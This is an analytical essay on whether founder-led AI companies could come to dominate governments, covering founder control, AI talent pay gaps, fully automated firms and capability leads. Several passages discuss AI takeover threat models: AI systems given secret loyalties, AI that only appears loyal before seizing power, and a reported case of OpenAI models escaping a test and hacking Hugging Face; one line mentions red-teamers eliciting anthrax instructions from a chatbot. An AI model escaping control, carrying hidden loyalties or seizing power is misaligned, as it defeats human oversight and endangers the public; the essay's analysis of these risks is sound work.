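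Governments can move very fast once they decide something is an emergency, but that decision can take years. Albert Einstein signed his letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, three years before Groves took over the Manhattan Project. If AI ever makes a six-month lead worth years of ordinary progress, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a government that took three years to become alarmed would be too late, however well it performed afterwards. A founder who already believes in superintelligence doesn't need to be convinced first. I think that advantage matters more than being able to build a data centre in four months.

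### What happens when the founder is wrong?

The same authority has also let Zuckerberg lose a lot of money. In October 2021 he renamed Facebook as Meta, after the metaverse. He expected people to work and socialise in this set of virtual worlds, but few wanted to. Reality Labs, the division that develops the metaverse and Meta's headsets and smart glasses, had operating losses of more than $80 billion from 2020 through 2025. The glasses have sold well, so not all of that money was wasted.

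Investors tried to stop Zuckerberg. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022, and in October of that year the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged him to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. The pressure had some effect, and he cut 11,000 jobs across the company the next month. But Reality Labs' losses were larger in each of the next three years. At most companies, the board would probably have replaced him or made him cut the spending. Meta's other shareholders could not outvote him, and they bore most of the losses.

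*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder may pursue a costly vision that increases his personal impact but exposes the company to too much risk. Freedom from short-term pressure let Zuckerberg spend on the metaverse and now lets him spend on AI, but that freedom does not in itself make AI a better investment than the metaverse.

Davis argues in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?* (2026) that the whole American system of corporate oversight depends on being able to replace a chief executive who fails. Paying him in shares gives him a reason to do well, but that is not enough if he is inept or has poor judgement. O'Reilly describes boards, shareholder votes, courts and regulators in *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire* as feedback loops that correct a company when it goes wrong, and says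 Musk is removing them one by one.

Governments make large mistakes too, and one with no elections or independent courts may be worse at correcting them than Meta is. Meta could absorb its mistake because advertising kept bringing in money and nobody was trying to destroy the company. A company openly trying to become more powerful than states would have much less room for error, and a founder who had survived by making large bets might be the wrong person to lead it.

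### Would a good founder be good at politics?

Ford also tried politics. In December 1915 he sailed to Europe on a ship he had chartered, with a group of peace activists, hoping to end the First World War. He soon went home, and the war lasted almost three more years. In 1918 he narrowly lost a race for the US Senate in Michigan, where he was a major employer and a celebrity.

Other founders have done better in politics. Silvio Berlusconi, who had built Italy's largest private television business, launched a political party in January 1994 and won a general election two months later. His coalition collapsed before the end of that year, but he later returned to office. Thaksin Shinawatra, the founder of a Thai telecommunications company, became prime minister in 2001 and won re-election by a landslide, but the army removed him in 2006. Both men quickly turned business success into political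 power, but neither could protect that power from people who did not work for him.

Musk's record is similar. He spent more than $250 million on the 2024 American elections and then led the new administration's cost-cutting effort for about four months. He had talked of saving $2 trillion but fell far short. In April 2025 his preferred candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court lost by ten points despite more than $20 million of support from Musk and groups he funded. By June Musk was quarrelling with President Trump in public.

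Four men are too few to generalise from, and I chose them because they are well known. But there is a plausible reason why the skills might not transfer. A founder's employees have agreed to work for him, and he can dismiss those who get in the way, while a politician has to deal with rivals, voters, judges and generals whom he did not choose and often cannot remove.

Superintelligent AI might make up for a founder's lack of political skill by giving him better advice than any human could. If so, the founder's leadership would matter mostly before the company had such AI, when he was deciding what to build and how much to spend. After that, a mediocre chief executive with the same AI might be just as dangerous as the founder.

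## Do AI companies hold talent that governments lack?

Founders need specialists to build their AI systems, and very few of those specialists work for governments. In 2024, companies hired 288 people with new AI doctorates from American and Canadian universities, while universities hired 145 and governments hired nine, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. In 2010, companies hired 76 and universities hired 72.

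Companies' share of new graduates fell from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, because universities hired more people while companies hired about as many as before. Companies also recruit established academics, whom these figures exclude. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly seven million papers, which found that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

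The research group Epoch AI recorded 95 notable AI models in 2025. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of them alone and five with universities, while universities produced one alone and other organisations produced two. The breakdown has no category for governments. Epoch AI picks the models by hand and could not have included one that an intelligence agency had built in secret. Governments can build good models if they pay for them. A research institute owned by the government of Abu Dhabi released Falcon, one of the best freely available language models of 2023. Still, no government is known to have built a model that rivals the leading companies' best.

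Companies in general have this advantage, so it is only weak evidence that founder-led companies are better placed than others. OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, more than anyone else, but Google, which no founder runs from day to day, came second with 12.

### Why don't governments just hire them?

Meta made the biggest known offers in the summer of 2025, while Zuckerberg was assembling his superintelligence division. Its top packages could reach $300 million over four years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Meta reportedly offered $250 million, also over four years, to Matt Deitke, a young researcher who had co-founded a start-up. A Meta spokesman called such reports false and said the packages had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

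Even if Meta is right, ordinary senior pay is more than enough to outbid a government. In July 2025, senior AI researchers could expect $3 million to $7 million a year, according to TechSpot. Top pay in China was about $2.8 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* in November 2026. US federal pay scales reach only about $250,000, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Most job offers at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2026 were between £65,000 and £145,000.

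David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Canadian members of parliament that this "huge imbalance" would take a long time to correct. According to his testimony on openparliament.ca, companies can pay so much because investors expect them to build AGI and superintelligence and make trillions of dollars. Government agencies that test AI can't raise money this way. Krueger thought governments should probably start by regulating the companies more seriously, since matching their expertise would be very difficult.

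Ning Mingliang (2026), a Chinese commentator, argues that the huge salaries for AI talent will last only as long as the biggest technology companies have the cash to keep spending on data centres and chips. If he is right, the gap between companies and governments could shrink when investors lose faith.

Citizenship rules, as well as pay, limit whom the US government can hire. Stanford HAI found that 55 per cent of the people who earned doctorates in AI software fields at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. Most federal jobs are open only to citizens, so the government could not hire most of those graduates at any salary unless it changed its rules.

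### Building AI and understanding it

Without these people, a state would struggle to build a frontier model even if it had the money for the chips. It also struggles to understand the models that companies build, though that takes far fewer people.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for understanding advanced AI, had about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the think tank IFP. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, and in May 2026 IFP estimated that CAISI needed at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration had asked of it. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, the 2026 budget would cover about 43 people if CAISI spent it on nothing else, or less than three months of Deitke's reported package.

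As a result, officials learn late about things they urgently need to know. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). According to IFP, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still did not have access to the model weeks after its release.

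Officials can't learn much from published work either. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Krueger told the Canadian parliament that until perhaps five years ago, companies published most of their research, so outside experts could understand how the most advanced systems worked and check them for safety.

Britain has done much better than the United States at understanding AI. Its AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, roughly six times CAISI's budget. Its leaders include people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so evidently some good researchers will accept a large pay cut for work they think is important. The institute tests leading models before companies release them. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four of its experts were tricking a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax,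 according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised the institute another £120 million in October.

But the institute can test unreleased models only if companies give it access. The same October package included £100 million of public money for a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute resources worth up to £200 million, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). A government that relies on companies for access to models and for laboratory resources may hesitate to regulate them harshly.

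More talent would not help a government that didn't want to use it. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) does not establish that the reports were true. If they were, the public would not have learned more about the models even if CAISI had hired more experts.

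### Does the talent belong to the company?

Unlike a company's computers and models, its researchers can leave. IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) reported that Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal that brought him back from his own start-up. Despite its spending, Meta lost more research scientists in a year (785) than it hired (778), according to figures Ning cites.

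Researchers who leave take their knowledge with them. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn describes this knowledge as a recipe covering which data to mix, which training methods to choose and which experiments have already failed. One recruiter told the site that only about 200 people in China could lead a large training run. ChinaTechNews reported that nearly 70 specialists left the main AI research team at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in the year to November 2026, and that about 30 of them joined its rival Tencent.

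When researchers move between companies, it becomes harder for any one company to dominate. If a researcher leaves Google for OpenAI, companies as a group keep their lead over governments, but Google's lead over OpenAI shrinks. To dominate, a company would need to keep its best people, or at least their secrets, long enough to turn a technical lead into a more lasting advantage.

In early 2025, a venture capitalist argued in Brookings' *Researchers United?* that researchers might also restrain their own chief executive. One expert estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and replacements took years to train. An AI company might not survive losing its researchers, so its leaders had to listen to them. The article suggested that employees organise and perhaps ask for a representative on the board.

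It also admitted that perhaps no single employee can stop the release of a dangerous model, and that leaders control the budgets. People who resign in protest make room for others who often share their ideas but may have no more influence. Four-year pay packages give researchers another reason to keep quiet, because someone who quits after one year usually gives up most of the money.

Staff may also use their power to support a founder. In 2023 OpenAI's employees helped bring Altman back by threatening to leave. Brockman and Sutskever had warned in 2017 that the threat to leave would weaken as a company approached AGI. It would weaken further if AI could do the researchers' work.

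Employee protests have sometimes worked, at least for a while. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. In early 2026 nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating with the Pentagon at the time.

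### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint statement by AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories by the end of the day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on August 2.

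The employees warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, so the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They wanted the ability to slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder, but did not ask for a pause.

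Some company leaders supported the letter. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced. The signatories asked nothing of any chief executive and did not threaten to resign, so the letter is weak evidence that staff could stop a founder who wanted to seize power.

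It is better evidence that employees of rival companies can organise quickly. More than a thousand of the people with the most AI expertise also said publicly that they needed a government to do something their employers could not do alone. A founder who planned to defy governments would employ some of these people, and they could warn officials or the press.

### How states borrow talent

Governments have overcome a shortage of talent before without matching private salaries. Few of the physicists needed for the Manhattan Project worked for the US government at the start, so General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, borrowed them from other employers. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium factory at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Britain sent about two dozen scientists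 to Los Alamos, and the army assigned drafted soldiers with technical training to work there.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, earned $10,000 a year in 1943. PYMNTS's *AI Salaries Surpass Those of NBA Stars and A-Bomb Maker* put this at $190,865 in 2025 money. That is slightly less than the $195,200 that the US government paid its top ordinary grade in Washington in 2025. Many of the scientists joined him because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. A government could probably recruit AI researchers in the same way if the researchers believed the danger was as great and most of them agreed that their own government was the right one to help.

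The physicists had some bargaining power. Groves wanted to make them army officers, and Oppenheimer was willing, but other leading scientists refused to work in a military laboratory. Robert Bacher accepted a job on the understanding that he would resign the day the laboratory became military. The army gave way, and the scientists remained civilians.

They had much less influence over what the government did with the bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it against Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. By then the scientists had finished most of the work, so a threat to leave would have achieved little.

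Oppenheimer's influence lasted longer, but it depended on the government's permission. In July 1943 Groves ordered officials to clear him for secret work despite his communist associations, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". After the war Oppenheimer chaired the main committee of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman went ahead with other scientists.

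In December 1953 the US government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, relying largely on associations it had known about for a decade. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed, four to one, in June 1954, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The US energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death.

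The government could discard Oppenheimer because it owned the laboratories, the factories and the bombs. An AI company is in a stronger position than he was because it owns its models and often its computers. A state that hired away the company's researchers would still need computers and models for them to work with.

States still borrow talent, mostly on a small scale. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can borrow staff from other agencies, but the Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks such stopgaps would not be enough even for a minimal version of the centre. China has used more pressure, reportedly telling leading AI researchers in 2025 to avoid travelling to the United States.

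### Does AI talent help with policing, diplomacy or war?

AI talent helps most in cyber warfare, where the work is closest to what AI companies already do. A team that can build a model like Mythos may be able to find weaknesses in a government's computers faster than the government can repair them. Researchers at these companies could also design better surveillance systems and autonomous weapons than most states could produce alone.

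The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty and more than 700,000 state and local police officers. They have weapons, training and the legal authority to use force. Many also know the places where they work better than a machine-learning researcher does. A company could hire some of them, but hiring a general would not give it command of his troops.

Companies have already recruited people with political and diplomatic experience. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024 and hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister, in 2025. Rishi Sunak, a former British prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic the same year. Companies can also outspend governments on lawyers. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) describes government lawyers as "hopelessly outgunned" when they try to apply competition and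 intellectual property law to technology companies.

These people can give a company political influence by helping it avoid regulation and win contracts, but they can't sign a treaty on a country's behalf or order its army to withdraw. To dominate governments, a company would need either the cooperation of people who have that authority or AI and machines powerful enough to make that authority irrelevant.

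## Could automation let one person run a company of any size?

Founders pay so much for researchers because their companies still need people. AI that could do every employee's job, including the researchers', would remove that need. It might also remove the limits on how large a company can grow. Even the largest companies today are small compared with the world economy. Musk has enough votes to direct SpaceX alone, but he can't supervise every employee.

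### Why companies stop growing

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that companies exist because buying each piece of work on the market is costly. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each transaction. An employee signs one contract and agrees to follow orders within certain limits, so the two sides don't have to negotiate again whenever the work changes.

He then asked why one big firm doesn't do everything. Organising work inside a company also costs something, and the cost tends to rise as the company grows. Managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes about where to put people and machines. So a company expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another company.

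Part of this cost comes from conflicting aims. The owners want profit, while a salesman wants commission and a department head wants a bigger budget. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and often knows more. Companies spend money on supervisors, audits and bonuses, which reduce the problem but never eliminate it. In a model by Dessein and Holden (2021), managers who enjoy power keep too many decisions for themselves, which leaves companies smaller and with fewer layers of management.

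Some loss of control would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that information degrades each time it passes between layers of management. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, quote his favourite illustration, an experiment in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each from the previous person's copy, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

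In Williamson's model, *a* is the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out, and *s* is the number of people each manager supervises. If the company has *N* workers at the bottom, the number of steps from top to bottom is the logarithm of *N* to base *s*, and the fraction of the leader's intentions that survives is

*a*^(log*ₛ* *N*)

Suppose each manager supervises ten people and *a*, the share of the leader's intentions that survives each step down the hierarchy, is 0.9. With 10,000 workers there are four steps, and 66 per cent of those intentions survive. With 100,000 there are five, and 59 per cent survive. If wages come to 60 per cent of what perfectly directed workers would produce, the smaller company can make money, but the larger one loses money even before it pays its managers. If *a* rises to 0.99, 94 per cent survive even with a million workers,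 so a modest improvement in how accurately instructions are passed down would allow a much bigger company.

### What if the workers were copies of one AI?

Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, considered a company whose workers are all copies of an AGI that shares the chief executive's aims. The company would avoid almost all the costs of conflicting aims. One copy could ask another for information and believe the answer, so the company wouldn't need to pay for audits or bonuses.

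The advantages of size would remain. A larger company can spread its fixed costs over more output, and monopolies that merge can stop overcharging each other. If one monopolist sells engines to another that builds aircraft, each adds its own markup, and they sell fewer aircraft than a merged company would. Dai saw no reason why one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy if efficiency were all that mattered.

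Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*, that an AI workforce would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe. Google would not lose an AI researcher the way it lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI, though a rival could still try to steal a copy.

But Dai was thinking mainly of countries. He thought some might nationalise all their productive resources, put them under a single AGI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader, and outcompete countries that refused to do the same. By his argument, whoever centralises first has the advantage. A government can take over an industry by passing a law, while a company has to buy it and may need permission.

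AI could also make companies smaller. Coase noted that an invention like the telephone can reduce both the cost of using the market and the cost of running a company, and that companies shrink if the cost of using the market falls more. AI agents could lower that cost by finding suppliers, comparing prices and drafting contracts very cheaply. Altman has predicted billion-dollar companies with only one person, and a world full of those might be less concentrated than today's.

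Which effect is larger depends on whether AIs that serve different owners can trust each other. If they can't, an AI negotiating for a supplier has a reason to withhold information, and merging with the supplier removes that reason. But Dai had also suggested that AIs with different goals might find ways to coordinate easily, for example by merging their goals. Separate companies could then get many of the same benefits without anyone owning them all.

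### Patel's automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how such a company might work in *What fully automated firms will look like*, which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. His example is a future Google with an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

The company first copies its best workers. Once it has an AI equal to a top engineer, it can run a million copies, each with the same skill and judgement. It can also copy whole teams that work well together. Copies of an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing all code and handling all negotiations according to the same plan.

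The copies' experience then flows back to a central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar". A human chief executive sees filtered reports, but the central AI could learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision, because AIs can share what they know directly. This would largely solve Williamson's problem, since information would no longer be distorted as each person in the chain passed it on.

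At that point computing power is the scarce resource, and the company uses most of it on the decisions that matter most. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on running the central AI, which could simulate several years of a market before choosing a strategy. For routine jobs, the company distils the central AI into smaller, cheaper specialists. A specialist that runs a data centre, for example, would know every component in it.

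Finally, an automated company could evolve by copying its best division, putting the copies to work in a new industry, and keeping whichever versions did well. Successful companies today can't reproduce this way because their people can't be copied along with their habits and working relationships. Patel then asks why an automated company would ever buy anything from anyone else, and whether the first one would take over the whole economy.

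He doesn't think this is inevitable, and he was only 25 per cent sure that his account was roughly right. Copies also cost money to run, so a company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more workers and letting each one think more. Copies share blind spots too, so if the original misjudges a market, every manager copied from it will do the same. The evolution that Patel describes needs variety, and a founder who wants every worker to think like him would remove it.

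### Can the centre know enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem in the comments on Dai's post. In his experience of large companies, he shared the company's aims but couldn't easily understand its plan because it was so big and complicated. Perfectly loyal AIs might have the same difficulty, because different parts of an organisation know different things and telling everyone everything takes a lot of time and effort.

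Dai replied that such a company could run each division almost as a separate business, with its own profits and losses, and have central management step in only where coordination is worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are probably the bigger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had told him that people who share exactly the same values can still coordinate badly.

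Friedrich Hayek made the classic version of this objection in 1945, against central planning of whole economies. Much useful knowledge is local and hard to put into words, and he argued that no single mind could ever collect it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, turn the argument into a model and ask what AI does to it. Imagine two cafes that either belong to a headquarters or belong to their managers. If the managers' knowledge can't be transferred, the managers should own the cafes, as Hayek would have expected. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central ownership is certain to be better when

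*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

*λ* measures how much more a manager's extra effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafes together, and *α* is the fraction of that effort's value the manager could get without headquarters. The threshold is 2.5 if the manager could get half the value alone, and 1.3 if the manager could get only a tenth.

Headquarters also needs to be able to process what it receives. With *N* cafes and a headquarters that can keep track of only *K* of them, the threshold becomes

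*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For 100 cafes and an *α* of 0.1, the threshold is about 11 if headquarters can follow ten cafes and about 1.1 if it can follow all of them. The real advantage of coordination could easily fall between those numbers, so better information processing alone could reverse the answer.

Some companies automated some management decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The four largest companies' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent, although computers are only one possible reason.

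Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to stay local even if AI makes every decision. Signals take time to travel, which matters for a drone in combat, and the centre has little data to learn from about rare situations. Local decisions also tend to work better in turbulent periods, and an intelligence explosion in which a company tried to overtake governments would be one.

I find Patel's own reason for doubt more convincing than Hayek's. Profits and losses correct a company's internal plans when they drift from reality. A company that owned everything would have no competitors to lose customers to and few outside prices to compare with its own, so it might become very wasteful and never find out. But it wouldn't necessarily lose power as a result. The Soviet Union allocated resources badly for decades and was still a superpower.

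### How much work does AI do now?

AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Those companies still compete fiercely for human researchers, so they evidently don't think AI can replace the best ones yet.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on other kinds of work. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well.

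| Date of result | Best AI system | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2, which gave about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

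Fable 5.2 got its score at a high effort setting, where it is strong but very expensive, according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026). A typical project is also much simpler than a job. The tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession from start to finish (Brand and Burnham, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, 2026). An employee also has to work out what needs doing, remember what happened last month and notice when the instructions no longer make sense.

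Epoch AI ran a test closer to employment, giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. So the best AI can do a large minority of small projects as well as a professional, but it can't yet replace a member of staff at a small research organisation, let alone run a company the size of Google.

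### The "fully general tech company"

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed a test for companies rather than AI systems. A "fully general tech company" is one that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. A company qualifies even if it never uses this ability, for example because it wants to avoid regulators.

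In 2021 Critch predicted that the first such company would appear between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he moved the forecast to between 2027 and 2033. That window opens next month, and no company is close. Google had invented the transformer and had its own chips, data centres and enormous profits, yet OpenAI beat it to the first hugely popular chatbot. Those advantages didn't guarantee Google the lead in its own field, so they would be even less likely to guarantee it the lead in an unrelated industry such as shipbuilding.

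The later part of the window is much more plausible. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, it could do most office work well before 2033, and a company with millions of capable AI workers could enter software, finance, law or advertising very quickly. Industries that make physical things would take longer to enter. Researchers testing a new medicine have to wait to see how it affects patients, and a chip factory takes years to build however good the plans are. I therefore expect a company that could lead most office-based industries to appear years before one that meets Critch's full definition.

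Robots would help one person run a large company, but they have to be built. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories mass-produce such robots. Until an AI company owned such factories, even a founder who no longer needed employees would depend on suppliers for robots, as well as for chips and electricity. Those suppliers could stop selling by choice or because a government ordered them to.

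### Workers who would not refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, civil servants to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this need spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end it by replacing those people with systems loyal to one leader. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, and the leader could even replace the allies who helped him take power.

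In the economist Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, labour's share of national income eventually falls towards zero as computing power grows. People could still refuse to work, but doing so would barely affect the economy, so they would have little bargaining power.

Employees can refuse an order or tell someone about it. Suppose a founder's plan requires 500 people to keep quiet, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is less than 1 per cent. If AI does the work and only five people need to know, the chance is 95 per cent. The founder would not have to persuade or threaten anyone else, and nobody could lead a staff revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

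AI workers don't have to be obedient, though. A company could train them to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought recommends that developers do so and check that the training works. This could restrain a founder better than human staff do. He can replace an engineer who objects with one who doesn't, but if one copy of an AI refuses, the others probably will too.

A founder might be able to get around an AI's refusals by having it retrained. Davidson and his co-authors imagine engineers who want a new AI system to follow ethical rules as well as the law. Management objects that this would harm productivity, and the engineers are overruled. The system later obeys unethical orders that are technically legal, which could include building secret loyalties into its successors. I think this is more realistic than a story about a scheming founder, because nobody has to be planning to seize power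 when they make the decision.

A company can automate only its own workforce this way. The soldiers, police officers and judges who might stop a founder work for the state, and they can still refuse to help him even if he replaces all his employees.

### What if the AI does not obey him?

A founder who replaces his staff with AI is betting that it will do what he wants. In Williamson's terms, AI could remove the losses between layers, but *a* would still be less than 1 if the AI's aims differed from the founder's. Every copy of the AI would then have the same fault. Human employees' conflicting aims also cause losses, but they rarely all conflict with the founder's in the same way.

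Present AI systems are not reliable enough for a founder to depend on them instead of staff. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were not carrying out a plan of Altman's. Forethought thinks that people might still seize power using AI that only appeared loyal, and hold it for a while before the AI took it from them. The founder's loss of power would do little to help anyone else. A cautious founder who knew of this risk might keep more human staff, because they would be the most likely to notice a problem. But a founder who feared that a rival was about to seize power first might decide that keeping them was too risky.

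## How could a lead in AI become power over governments?

Whether a founder with an obedient AI workforce could overcome a state depends first on how far his AI is ahead of everyone else's, including the AI the state could buy from his rivals.

### How a few months can become a huge gap

Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, wrote in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, she expects a lead of a few months to mean a much larger difference in capability.

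Suppose one company follows another along the same path, three months behind. If AI speeds up research about tenfold, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the leader gains two and a half years' worth of improvements before the follower starts to speed up. If the pace keeps doubling every three months, so does the gap in capability, even though the follower remains three months behind.

The gap shrinks again when the leader runs out of easy improvements and slows down, because the follower is still improving quickly. So a lead from an intelligence explosion is temporary unless the leader uses it to stay ahead. Forethought's report on coups suggests that a leader could prolong its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or even sabotaging them.

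A company could build up computing power quickly by buying chips. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 11, 2026). If total capacity grows at the same rate, chips less than a year old make up about 60 per cent of it. A company that bought every new chip for a year would then own most of the world's AI computing power, even if it had started with none. No company could afford that today, but one with far better AI might earn more from each chip than its rivals and outbid them.

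The leader could also stop selling its best models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep more of their most advanced systems for internal use, because automating their own researchers' work is so valuable and because secrecy helps them compete. That would also make it harder for rivals to catch up. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho (2026) describes how companies with less computing power now catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' innovations, or training their models on the output of the leaders' models. Rivals could not train on a model's output if the leader kept that model for internal use.

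### How large are the leads now?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, an eight-point gap on this index corresponded to about four months of progress, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). By that rough conversion, Anthropic was about two and a half months ahead.

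The lead soon shrank. Eight days later, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra just behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's best model (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place and that Google was closer to the lead than at any time since February.

Who is ahead also depends on the subject. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a benchmark of commercially valuable work in fields such as chip design and finance. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). But a company would not need to lead in every subject to dominate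 a state, since a large lead in hacking or weapons design might be enough.

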